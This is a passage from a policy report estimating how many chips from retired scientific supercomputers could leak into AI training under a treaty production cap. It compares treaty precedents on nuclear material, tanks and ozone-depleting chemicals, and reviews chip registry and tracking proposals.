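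According to the same report, resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s, and buyers who wanted hardware immediately had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Shortages like this raise the value of older chips. The rule also seems to have put hardware on the market elsewhere. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect. Owners who can no longer use their chips as planned have a reason to sell, and exempt laboratories might do the same if a treaty restricted how they used theirs.

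Prices rose this much even though China still had some legal supply. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August. In October, according to its *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*, Chinese companies ordered about 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the United States allows, but suppliers could fill only about 10 percent of the orders.

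### From Chinese prices to a production cap

Like buyers in Shenzhen, buyers under a tight production cap would want more new chips than they could get, and some would settle for old ones. The effect on prices could be even stronger, because China's shortage was local. When prices rose there, used A100s arrived from other countries. Chinese companies also have domestic chipmakers, and the largest have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to them. A worldwide cap would leave no outside supply of new chips and would presumably count Chinese chips too.

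On the other hand, a cap would let companies keep the chips they already own. China's AI companies started with much less hardware than their American competitors, so they had a greater need for any chips they could find. A treaty that also limited training, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, would reduce demand. A cap that allowed modest growth might leave the market no tighter than in 2026.

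The Chinese price also includes compensation for the risk of breaking the rules. One trader told the Financial Times that dealing in restricted chips had become increasingly risky for intermediaries, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Nvidia does not repair or support the restricted products, which should lower what buyers will pay. If a treaty left the resale of retired chips legal, sellers would have no such risk to charge for, and a laboratory could receive most of what the buyer paid. It might therefore have more reason to sell than the Chinese prices suggest.

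A cap would also change Kshirsagar's argument about electricity. He assumed that a data centre could replace an old chip with a better one and earn more from the same power. If the better chip is unavailable, the owner may have power to spare, and the old chip only needs to earn more than it costs to run. Old accelerators would therefore stay useful for longer, so their owners might sell fewer of them.

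It is hard to say how much this would raise the V100's price, because none of the Chinese reports gives a price for it. If its price only tripled, as that of A100 servers did, a V100 would cost $300. If buyers paid as much per unit of peak arithmetic speed as they did for the A100 at the top of the Chinese price range, it would cost about $4,300. The second figure is almost certainly too high, given the V100's small memory and ageing software. But even $300 is far more than the roughly $20 it might cost to detach a GPU from its board, and at that price Summit's full set would be worth about $8 million.

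High prices would show that retired chips had found buyers, but not that the buyers were training models. The Chinese companies that rebuilt A100s in 2025 mostly wanted them for running models, and the same would probably be true of many buyers under a cap. Chips used this way could still add to a company's training capacity. A company that serves chatbot users on 1,000 H100s could move that work to about 3,200 retired A100s with the same combined peak rate, and then train on the H100s. An inspector who examined the exempt A100s would find no training, even though they had freed the H100s for it.

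## Calculating how much training capacity retired machines could add

Titan, Summit and Sierra together had about 5,800 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.03 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Sending all three to AI companies would hardly have mattered. But Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, which are still running, together have about 20 times as much capacity, and under a production cap the same amount of leakage would be a larger share of new supply. With a fairly generous exemption, retired chips might add 1 or 2 percent a year to the capped output. If governments stopped production for everyone except scientists, retired chips would be everyone else's only new supply.

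These figures count a retired chip's whole capacity, whether its new owner uses it to train models or to run them.

### Summit's capacity

The estimate of 3,500 H100-equivalents for Summit is based on NVIDIA's rating for the V100, which gives the whole machine a peak of about 3.46 × 10^18 16-bit operations per second. Oak Ridge's figures differ slightly. Papatheodore's *Summit System Overview* lists 120 trillion operations per second per chip and, on one slide, 28,080 chips, which would make the total about 3,400 H100-equivalents.

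Training runs never reach the peak rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If Summit averaged 30 percent of its peak, it would take about 11 days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that the November 2025 draft treaty would allow in one run. It would take 75 days to match the computation used to train the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, and about three years to perform 10^26 operations.

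The 30 percent figure is an assumption, and probably a generous one. The Swiss team's Apertus run, on much newer chips, averaged 21 percent of peak if all 4,096 chips ran for the full three months. The RedPajama team used only a ninth of Summit's V100s. At 15 percent, Summit would need 22 days for 10^24 operations and six years for 10^26, about as long as it was in service.

Summit's V100s had about 442 terabytes of memory in total, as much as 5,500 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. But each V100 had only 16 gigabytes, and the links between them were slow. At 16 bytes per parameter, one Summit node could hold a model of about 6 billion parameters during training, compared with 40 billion for a server with eight H100s. Papatheodore's diagram of a node shows neighbouring accelerators exchanging data at 50 gigabytes per second, while all six share a 25-gigabyte-per-second connection to the rest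 of the machine. That leaves each accelerator about 4 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other nodes.

V100s also lack some of the number formats that newer chips use for training. An H100 doubles its rate to 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who uses it. V100s get no such speedup in training. Compared with H100s training in 8 bits, Summit would count for at most 1,750 H100-equivalents. Either figure would fall in proportion to the share of Summit's chips that no longer work.

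These calculations assume that the machine stays whole. Each of Summit's 256 compute racks held 108 V100s, or about 14 H100-equivalents, and drew up to 59 kilowatts, according to WikiChip's *Summit*. A buyer with one rack would need almost eight years to perform 10^24 operations at 30 percent of peak. If 256 buyers each took a rack, their total capacity would equal that of the whole machine, but none could finish a large run in a useful time unless they managed to train together over the internet.

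### Machines that have yet to retire

| Machine | Retirement | Accelerators | Peak 16-bit rate per chip (trillion per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | 2019 | 18,688 Nvidia K20X | 3.95 (32-bit; no tensor hardware) | about 75 |
| Summit | 2024 | 27,648 Nvidia V100 | 125 | 3,500 |
| Sierra | 2025 | about 17,280 Nvidia V100 (estimate) | 125 | 2,200 |
| Frontier | 2028–2031 | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 383 | 15,300 |
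| Aurora | 2031–2033 | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | 832 | 53,600 |
| El Capitan | 2031–2033 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 981 | 44,200 |

The rates are for dense arithmetic, so they exclude the speedup from skipping zeros, which doubles some advertised figures. The retirement dates for the last three machines are guesses based on six to eight years of service, except that Frontier could retire as early as 2028, when its successor is due. The chip counts for Aurora, at Argonne, and El Capitan, at Livermore, are the commonly quoted totals. As a rough check on El Capitan's total, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that AMD shipped about 57,500 MI300As in the first three quarters of 2024, more than enough to fill the machine.

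Titan's GPUs came out before Nvidia added tensor hardware, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step and perform most of the computation in AI training. They also had no fast 16-bit mode, so the table uses their 32-bit rate. Together, the 18,688 GPUs had less computing power than ten modern servers with eight H100s each, so the world lost almost no AI capacity when Regency shredded them.

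The three machines still running have about 113,000 H100-equivalents, but much of that may never reach an AI company. Livermore will probably destroy El Capitan's chips, because the machine took over Sierra's weapons work. Aurora's Intel accelerators are uncommon outside a few research centres, so a buyer would find less software and fewer spare parts for them than for Nvidia's. Frontier's AMD chips are easier to sell, but they are no faster at 8-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so Epoch AI's conversion would put Frontier at about 7,600 H100-equivalents, half the value in the table.

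European machines would add to the total. Alps has about 10,800 H100-equivalents and Leonardo roughly 4,400. Both are used for open science, and their Nvidia chips would probably be easier to sell than Aurora's.

### Comparison with the world's stock

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were probably operating, if installation takes three months. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. All six machines in the table, including those still running, add up to 119,000, or 0.6 percent of the total sold. In May 2026 the largest AI data centre, Meta's Prometheus, had 760,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, over 200 times as many as Summit.

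The comparison is inexact. Epoch AI converts chips by their 8-bit rates, which makes no difference for A100s but lowers the value of V100s and MI250Xs. Its Nvidia data start in 2022, so they leave out the V100s and the earliest A100s, and its database does not cover Intel's accelerators or subtract retired chips. These limitations probably don't change the result much, because sales have grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

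Retired supercomputers have mattered little mainly because chip output has grown so quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that pace lasted seven years, yearly output would grow about 600-fold, and a machine that took 1 percent of the chips made in its first year would equal less than 0.002 percent of a year's output when it retired. If a production cap held output level, the same machine would still equal 1 percent of a year's output at retirement.

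### A simple model of leakage

Leakage in any year depends on how many exempt chips laboratories bought one service life earlier and how many of them somebody resells in working order:

**yearly leakage = capped output × exempt share × fraction resold working**

The exempt share is the quantity of chips delivered to research centres outside the cap, as a percentage of capped output at the time of purchase. Suppose the cap is 1,000,000 H100-equivalents a year, the exempt share is 3 percent, and half of these chips are later resold in working order. Research centres then receive 30,000 H100-equivalents a year, and 15,000 a year pass to other users when the machines are retired. That is 1.5 percent of capped output, and about the capacity of Frontier.

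All three inputs are assumptions. The cap in this example is very tight by current standards. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Epoch AI's shipment estimates provide some evidence for the 3 percent. MI300As made up 3.2 percent of the AI capacity shipped in the third quarter of 2024, when El Capitan's chips were presumably shipping, and 1.7 percent over the first three quarters of that year. These figures don't equal science's share of the market, since laboratories also bought Nvidia chips and other customers bought some MI300As. Science's share has probably fallen since then. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents, and a purchase the size of El Capitan would have been 0.3 percent of that. Under a cap of 1 million, the same purchase would be 4.4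 percent, so a tighter cap requires a larger exempt share to meet the same scientific need.

The fraction resold is the least certain input. It was close to zero for Titan's GPUs, and it could be very high for standard Nvidia chips under a cap that made them expensive. The table keeps the cap at 1,000,000 and varies the other two inputs.

| Exempt share | Resold working | Yearly leakage (H100-equivalents) | Share of capped output |
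|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 500 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50% | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| 3% | 50% | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 90% | 27,000 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 90,000 | 9% |

The last row is realistic only if the exemption is badly written, for instance if AI companies can register their own data centres as research centres. The misuse would then begin as soon as the chips arrived, and what happened to them at retirement would be a minor concern. In the other rows leakage stays below 3 percent, because it can never exceed the exempt share. Negotiators can therefore limit leakage by keeping the exemption small, without knowing where retired chips end up.

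If a cap began in 2028 and exempt machines ran for seven years, the first exempt chips would not leak until 2035. Until then, the machines being retired would be ones that laboratories bought before the cap, including Frontier and Aurora. Those machines would not have needed an exemption, so a rule for exempt chips would not cover them. If the technical difficulties didn't put off buyers, these two machines alone could release 69,000 H100-equivalents, more than four years of leakage in the main example.

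The delay would matter more if the cap tightened over time. If the cap fell from 1,000,000 to 250,000 over those seven years, the 15,000 H100-equivalents that leaked in the seventh year would be 6 percent of that year's output instead of 1.5 percent.

Leakage would matter less if the cap limited the number of chips instead of their total capacity and manufacturers kept improving their designs. An H100 has eight times the peak rate of a V100, which came out five years earlier. At that pace, chips made seven years later would be about 18 times as powerful, so 15,000 leaked chips would equal less than 0.1 percent of the new capacity. But total capacity would still grow quickly under that kind of cap, which would be a bigger problem than leakage.

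### If production for everyone else stops

Under a complete halt with a scientific exemption, the exemption would have to be a fixed quantity instead of 3 percent of the total, because the total would otherwise be zero. If it stayed at 30,000 H100-equivalents a year and half of the retired chips were still resold, the same 15,000 a year would be the only hardware added to the world's AI capacity outside science.

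Total capacity would still shrink for a long time, because existing chips would wear out much faster than leaked ones arrived. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. At that rate, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would lose between 3.3 and 6.7 million a year, and leakage would replace less than half a percent of the loss. Owners would surely take better care of chips they couldn't replace, but even if the chips lasted 20 years, leakage would replace only 1.5 percent of the loss.

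The effect would be larger once the older chips were gone. If leaked chips worked for another five years on average, about 75,000 H100-equivalents of them would be working at any time, and they would eventually make up all the AI capacity outside science. One owner who collected them all and ran them at 30 percent of peak could perform 10^26 operations in 52 days. Even the 15,000 H100-equivalents leaked in a single year could perform 10^24 operations in under three days.

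How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If governments want to slow the growth of AI, an extra 1.5 percent a year is well within the error of any estimate of world production, and inspectors' time would be better spent elsewhere. If they want to make it physically impossible for anyone to train a large model, a few thousand unaccounted-for H100-equivalents in one building are too many, and one retired machine the size of Summit could be enough. A halt is closer to the second aim, so it needs much stricter rules for retired chips than a cap that allows a million new H100-equivalents a year.

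### When old chips are worth running

Someone also has to want to buy the old chips, which are expensive to run. H100s with Summit's capacity would need about 5 megawatts, compared with Summit's 13. The H100s themselves would draw about 2.5 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips.

The cost of the extra power depends on local prices. The figures below assume that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centre space costs $150 a month per kilowatt. They also assume that the V100s are free, new hardware lasts five years and all the machines run continuously. They leave out staff, repairs and moving costs. Epoch AI puts hardware prices at about $35,000 per H100, including its share of the server, and $44,000 to $49,000 per chip for Nvidia's newer GB200 racks. Each GB200 chip provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents of computing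 power.

| Hardware | Electricity | Space | Purchase | Total per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit's V100s, free | $0.30 | $0.76 | – | $1.06 |
| New H100s | $0.11 | $0.29 | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| New GB200 racks | $0.08 | $0.20 | $0.42 | $0.70 |

Electricity for all of Summit would cost about $9 million a year and space another $23 million. Free V100s would be slightly cheaper than new H100s, but about 50 percent more expensive than new GB200s. A company that can order the latest chips would therefore turn Summit down even if it were free. The price of a GB200 would have to rise from about $47,000 per chip to $88,000 before the V100s broke even.

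That is the break-even point if a V100 does as much useful work per unit of peak speed as a GB200. If the V100's small memory and missing number formats halve that amount, the GB200 price would have to reach about $205,000, more than four times today's price. A moderate shortage would probably not bring V100s back into large-scale training.

A company with spare power in an existing building pays only for electricity, so the V100s cost it 30 cents an hour, compared with 50 cents for GB200s. Few AI companies are in that position today, but more could be if a cap or halt were imposed and failing chips left racks empty.

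If no new chips were available at any price, running V100s would be profitable whenever the work was worth more than $1.06 per H100-equivalent hour, which is the cost of electricity and space. H100s already rented for more than twice that in October 2026. But the cheapest V100 offer in September was 5.3 cents per chip-hour, or only 42 cents per H100-equivalent hour, so customers evidently value a V100's arithmetic much less than an H100's. V100 rents would have to rise to about two and a half times that offer to cover electricity and space. A tight cap could plausibly cause such a rise, since the price of A100 servers in China tripled within months.

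The present shortage could also get worse even without a cap. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the hardware supply.

Titan's GPUs would fail this test in any market. Titan drew about 5 megawatts on average for 75 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $19 per H100-equivalent-hour. Chips from the machines now in service would pass much more easily than Summit's. With the same assumptions and Epoch AI's power ratings for the chips, Frontier's accelerators would cost about 74 cents per H100-equivalent-hour to run and El Capitan's about 44 cents. If the chips were given away, Frontier's would already be nearly as cheap as new GB200s, and El Capitan's would be considerably cheaper.

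By the time those machines retire, their chips will also be inefficient compared with newer ones, unless a cap or a halt has kept newer chips off the market. A laboratory that retired Frontier under a cap would therefore have more than four times Summit's capacity to dispose of, at about 70 percent of the running cost.

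## How treaties on nuclear material, tanks and ozone-depleting chemicals treat exempt and retired goods

Several treaties cover goods that are exempt from a limit or no longer in use. Nuclear safeguards let a country exempt small amounts of material, up to a fixed national total. The treaty that limited tanks in Europe let armies set old ones aside without counting them toward the limit, but usually only about 200 at a time. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put no limit on trade in used chemicals, and smugglers passed off new chemicals as recycled. A scientific exemption with no rules for retired chips would most resemble the Montreal Protocol.

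### Nuclear material

Under a system called safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each government keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check those accounts against their own measurements. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the standard terms.

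Safeguards on nuclear material within a country normally end only when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, is too diluted for any nuclear use relevant to safeguards, or is "practicably irrecoverable". Taking material out of service does not end them, so spent fuel from a closed reactor must still be accounted for because somebody could extract plutonium from it.

Computing does not use up chips, so only destruction would clearly meet a similar test. Negotiators could treat obsolescence as a form of dilution and release chips as slow as Titan's. But dilution is hard to reverse, whereas an old chip can become worth running again when new ones are scarce.

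Exemption applies to material that is still usable. A government can ask the IAEA to exempt gram quantities in measuring instruments, or recoverable material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics. It can also ask for exemptions for other material up to set limits, including a combined total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

The one-kilogram limit counts material more heavily if it is more useful for weapons, much as H100-equivalents count faster chips more heavily. Plutonium counts in full. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. A kilogram of 4 percent reactor fuel counts as only 8 grams (5 × 0.04² = 0.008), so a country could exempt 125 kilograms of it.

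The limits apply to the total material exempt at any one time, so a government cannot build up a large stock by exempting a little each year. A yearly allowance for chips would not prevent this. If research centres received 30,000 exempt H100-equivalents a year and ran them for seven years, they would eventually hold 210,000.

Safeguards must apply to exempt material again if a government wants to process or store it with safeguarded material. American law also bars nuclear facilities from exporting exempt material until the IAEA has put it back under safeguards, according to FindLaw.

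A separate rule covers material for permitted military uses, such as submarine fuel. Safeguards stop only while the material is in that use and resume as soon as it returns to peaceful nuclear work. Until then, the government must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity. A scientific exemption could work similarly, ending for each chip when a laboratory removed it from the exempt machine.

All these triggers depend on governments being honest about what they do with the material. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) describes how an Iraqi laboratory processed an exempt spent fuel element in 1988 and extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium. The laboratory later separated another 2.7 grams from fuel that Iraq had made itself, this time in violation of Iraq's safeguards agreement.

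Iraq argued that the second batch was too small to matter. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the German representative replied that the agency might have exempted that amount if Iraq had reported it. He considered the excuse invalid because Iraq had not done so.

The few grams of plutonium mattered less than the experience of reprocessing. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. According to Albright, the staff already had experience of laboratory-scale reprocessing, and their equipment was ready when Allied bombing destroyed it in January 1991. The exempt fuel element probably added only a little to their experience, because the laboratory had already spent four years testing its methods on unirradiated fuel.

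The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) tightened the rules for exempt material. Governments that accept it must report where most of their exempt material is and what they use it for, with yearly updates. They must also report the location of waste that contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, even after safeguards on it have ended, and give 180 days' notice before processing it further. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with a day's notice, but may not check the reports "mechanistically or systematically". This is a light form of lifecycle tracking that relies mainly on governments' own reports.

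Chips should be easier to account for than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium in bulk, so their results include an amount unaccounted for and a margin of error, but they can check for each chip individually by its serial number. However, nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors find in environmental samples. A chip in a warehouse leaves no such traces, so inspectors would have fewer ways to find missing chips if a laboratory's records were wrong.

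The nuclear precedent is also weak evidence of what the United States and China would accept. The five recognised nuclear powers, including these two, choose which of the 1997 measures to apply to themselves. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require both countries to accept much more intrusive inspection.

### Tanks and aircraft awaiting disposal

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in November 1990, dealt with old equipment more directly. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar limits on armoured vehicles and attack helicopters. The limits applied to holdings, so an army already at its limit could not add new tanks and keep all its old ones.

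The treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes, left several kinds of equipment out of the count, including equipment that a country used only for research and development. The research exemption had no limit on the number of items, but a country that reported unusually high numbers of exempt items for more than two years in a row had to explain them if asked. That rule may have been enough for tanks, since few armies need thousands of them for research, but it would be a weak safeguard for chips because a single research centre can plausibly ask for tens of thousands.

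Equipment awaiting disposal was also exempt, but under much stricter conditions. A country could exempt up to 1 percent of its total holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. At most 200 of the 250 could be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery, and at most 50 could be aircraft or helicopters. Countries had to keep this equipment at no more than eight declared sites, where inspectors could distinguish it from anything else stored there.

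The commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* explains that this exception let an army bring in new tanks before it had destroyed the old ones. The ceiling was meant to stop countries from stockpiling "retired" equipment that they could put back into service. After setting a tank aside, a country still had to dispose of it under the treaty's procedures or take it out of the treaty area. Every year it had to tell the other members what it had set aside, and it could not refuse inspections of the sites.

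A ceiling like this would suit chips, but 1 percent might be too low because a supercomputer's chips all retire at once. A country would need total holdings of 350,000 H100-equivalents to set aside Summit's 3,500 under a 1 percent ceiling. The United States has far more than that if company data centres count, but even Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan together would fall well short if only research machines count.

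The treaty also specified what counted as destruction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* gives four ways to destroy a tank: cutting, explosives, crushing and smashing. Smashing required dropping a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in one. The gun also had to be visibly damaged. A crew could destroy an aircraft by cutting the fuselage into three parts or compressing it by 30 percent in one dimension.

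Countries could keep any parts that the protocol did not require them to destroy. An equivalent rule for accelerators could require laboratories to destroy the package containing the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, and let them sell the rest. Titan's recycler did roughly this when it shredded the GPUs and sold the ordinary memory.

A limited number of tanks could become bulldozers, cranes or fire engines instead. The country first had to disable the gun and cut away part of the armour, and inspectors could check the result. If it then gave up on the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle. Converting an accelerator would be much harder. A tank can still push earth without its gun, but a chip needs the same arithmetic circuits to run a climate model as to train a language model. A chip moved to a civilian university could therefore still train language models.

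The treaty on tanks also capped the accidental losses a country could count toward its required reductions, at 1.5 percent of its permitted holdings. The country had to report each loss within seven days and provide evidence within 90. Supercomputers would need a larger allowance, since about 1 percent of Cheyenne's nodes failed in its last six months alone. Officials would also need to examine the failed chips, because a laboratory could otherwise report working ones as broken and sell them.

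The treaty achieved its main numerical aim. Its members recorded that they had met the overall limits in a 1999 agreement to revise the treaty, published by the OSCE. Verification included on-site monitoring of weapons destruction, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This is good evidence that military rivals can agree on how to destroy valuable equipment and watch each other do it.

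The treaty's main gap was that a country could take equipment off the count by moving it out of the treaty area. According to the commentary, countries with territory outside the area would probably do this instead of using the disposal exception. The Soviet Union, for example, could send tanks east of the Urals. A chip agreement that left out some countries would have the same gap if laboratories could sell their retired chips in those countries.

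The treaty no longer limits Russian forces. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2023) reports that in July 2007 Russia announced it would suspend its obligations after 150 days. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended their participation. Russia's reports and inspections ended, but the tanks already cut up remained destroyed. If a chip treaty collapsed, chips that officials had only tracked could similarly be put to any use, unlike those that had been destroyed.

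### New chemicals sold as recycled

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest of the three precedents to a production cap. It limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. In 1992 its members excluded trade in used and recycled chemicals from this calculation. This was sensible because these chemicals had already been counted when they were new, and reusing them reduced the need to make more.

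That reasoning would not cover exempt chips, because they were never counted when new. The decision also created a loophole for goods that did count. If an importer declared 30 tonnes of new chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as recycled, the country's official consumption did not rise, even though 30 more tonnes had entered its market.

After rich countries banned new production of CFCs, owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed them, and smugglers could get a cheap supply from developing countries, which were still allowed to make them. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a London-based campaign group, reports that Chinese production grew from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. The group believed that significant amounts were going to Europe and the United States, some falsely labelled as recycled and some disguised as legal substitutes.

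Estimates of the total illegal trade vary widely. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Unfinished Business* (2022) puts it at 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the industry group EFCTC, puts it at up to 38,000 tons, or 20 percent of legal trade. Neither figure shows how much of the trade used false recycled labels, and smugglers also used other methods. Down To Earth reports that Italian customs officers in 1996 intercepted 8.5 tonnes that had no licence and about 30 tonnes labelled as a different refrigerant.

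Members of the protocol responded in 1997 by agreeing to require licences for imports and exports. The requirement covers new, used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). Recycled chemicals still do not count as consumption, but officials now have to approve each importer or shipment, depending on the national system. The controls apply when chemicals cross a border, and customs officers do most of the checking.

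Licensing did not end the smuggling. Between 2002 and 2024, 49 members reported cases, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The problem is therefore widespread, but the number of members reporting doesn't measure its scale, and the reports include chemicals that the protocol restricted only later. It is also hard to tell how much worse the smuggling would have been without licences.

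Under a production cap on chips, anyone who passed off new chips as retired ones would avoid the limit in the same way. Chips would also be easier to smuggle than tonnes of gas. Sixteen H100s would fit in a car, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Chips are much easier to identify than CFCs. Well-cleaned recycled CFCs are chemically almost the same as new ones, so an officer may have only the paperwork to go on. An officer could look up a chip's serial number in the manufacturer's records to see when it was made and who first bought it. This works only if the manufacturer shares its records and somebody checks them. The US military also had codes for its surplus equipment, but it still sold items it should have destroyed.

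### Whether a single chip is dangerous enough to track

Nuclear rules may seem far too strict for chips, since a few kilograms of plutonium can destroy a city and one accelerator can do very little. An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak rate would need about 107 years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit for one training run. One of Summit's V100s would need almost 850 years. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that developing the most advanced AI takes thousands of chips.

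The objection is right about a single chip, but nuclear safeguards also exempt small amounts of material. Their stated aim is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities". According to estimates in a report from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, depending on the designer's skill. The one-kilogram exemption is therefore a sixth to a third of what such a bomb needs, though a very skilled designer might make a one-kiloton bomb with it.

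A similar allowance for chips would be roughly 18 to 36 H100-equivalents, or 140 to 280 V100s. That is a sixth to a third of the approximately 107 H100s needed to perform 10^24 operations within a year at 30 percent of peak. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of one year, but it suggests that even a rule as strict as the nuclear one would not require officials to track individual cards.

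The nuclear allowance covers a whole country, but the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to each group of chips. A dealer could divide Summit's V100s into 346 lots, each within the draft's memory and computing limits, and a limit on each lot would not stop one buyer from secretly reuniting them.

Age also affects chips and plutonium differently. Weapon-grade plutonium remains usable for decades, while an accelerator soon falls behind newer chips. Until it breaks down, however, an accelerator can contribute as many operations to a training run as when it was new. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10^24 operations more capable over time. A retired machine could therefore train a more dangerous model in 2035 than it could have when it was new.

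## Ways to stop exempt chips adding to training capacity: tracking, destruction, return and quota accounting

Under a production cap, governments could count research centres' purchases toward the cap from the start, which would deal with leakage without tracking any chips. Tracking every exempt chip until it is destroyed would probably be affordable too, since a 2023 American plan estimated that a larger audit programme would cost about $11 million a year. Tracking would be most useful if an agreement stopped production for everyone except scientists, because there would be no wider cap to count their chips toward.

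### Following a chip to the shredder

Lifecycle tracking depends on a chip registry, a database that lists each chip by a unique identifier along with its holder and location. For an accelerator in an exempt supercomputer, the procedure could run like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the chip a permanent identifier and enters it in the registry.
2. The research centre scans the chip on installation and records which machine and node it is in.
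3. If the chip fails, staff report its removal and the identifier of its replacement. The failed chip stays in the registry, because somebody might repair it.
4. Before a sale, gift or return to the manufacturer, the holder names the recipient, and the recipient confirms the delivery.
5. When the machine shuts down, workers scan every chip as they remove it, and officials compare the result with the registry.
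6. At the shredder, witnesses scan each chip again and sign a certificate that lists the identifiers. Only then do officials close the entries.

Repair reports could cover a large share of the chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 5 percent of A100s fail each year. Nvidia's specifications imply a rate of about 0.9 percent, but Titan's GPUs had failed about five times as often as their specifications implied, and CNAS assumed the same for A100s. If Frontier's accelerators failed at the 5 percent rate, Oak Ridge would remove about 2,000 a year, or nearly 14,000 over seven years, which is more than a third of the number installed. A rule that applied only at shutdown would miss all of them.

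The certificate at the end has to list individual chips, unlike the public account of Titan's recycling, which does not even count them.

### What the published proposals cover

Several proposals describe parts of this procedure. One of the earliest, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), calls for an international group of governments to maintain a directory of chip owners. Owners would update it when they resold or damaged chips. Inspectors would check it against random samples and investigate if one owner reported losing or destroying many chips. Later that year, CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips, in which owners would report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. CNAS did not specify how owners should prove that they had destroyed a chip.

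Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed recording chips from fabrication to destruction. He also proposed a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each stage. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would have to answer for it. Belfield thought officials could start a registry with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That might be enough to record most new chips, but none of the six normally disposes of a national laboratory's old supercomputer, so officials would also need reports from research centres and from refurbishers such as HPE.

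The 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would use a database to log each chip's serial number, owners, declared use and transfers, with audits of the facilities that hold high-risk chips. But its section on chain of custody has no step for retirement or destruction, so a shredded chip could have the same record as one that had sat in a warehouse for years.

None of these plans requires a scientific breakthrough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates a registry that tracks chips until they are destroyed as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The paper rates physical inspection as deployable now, though inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

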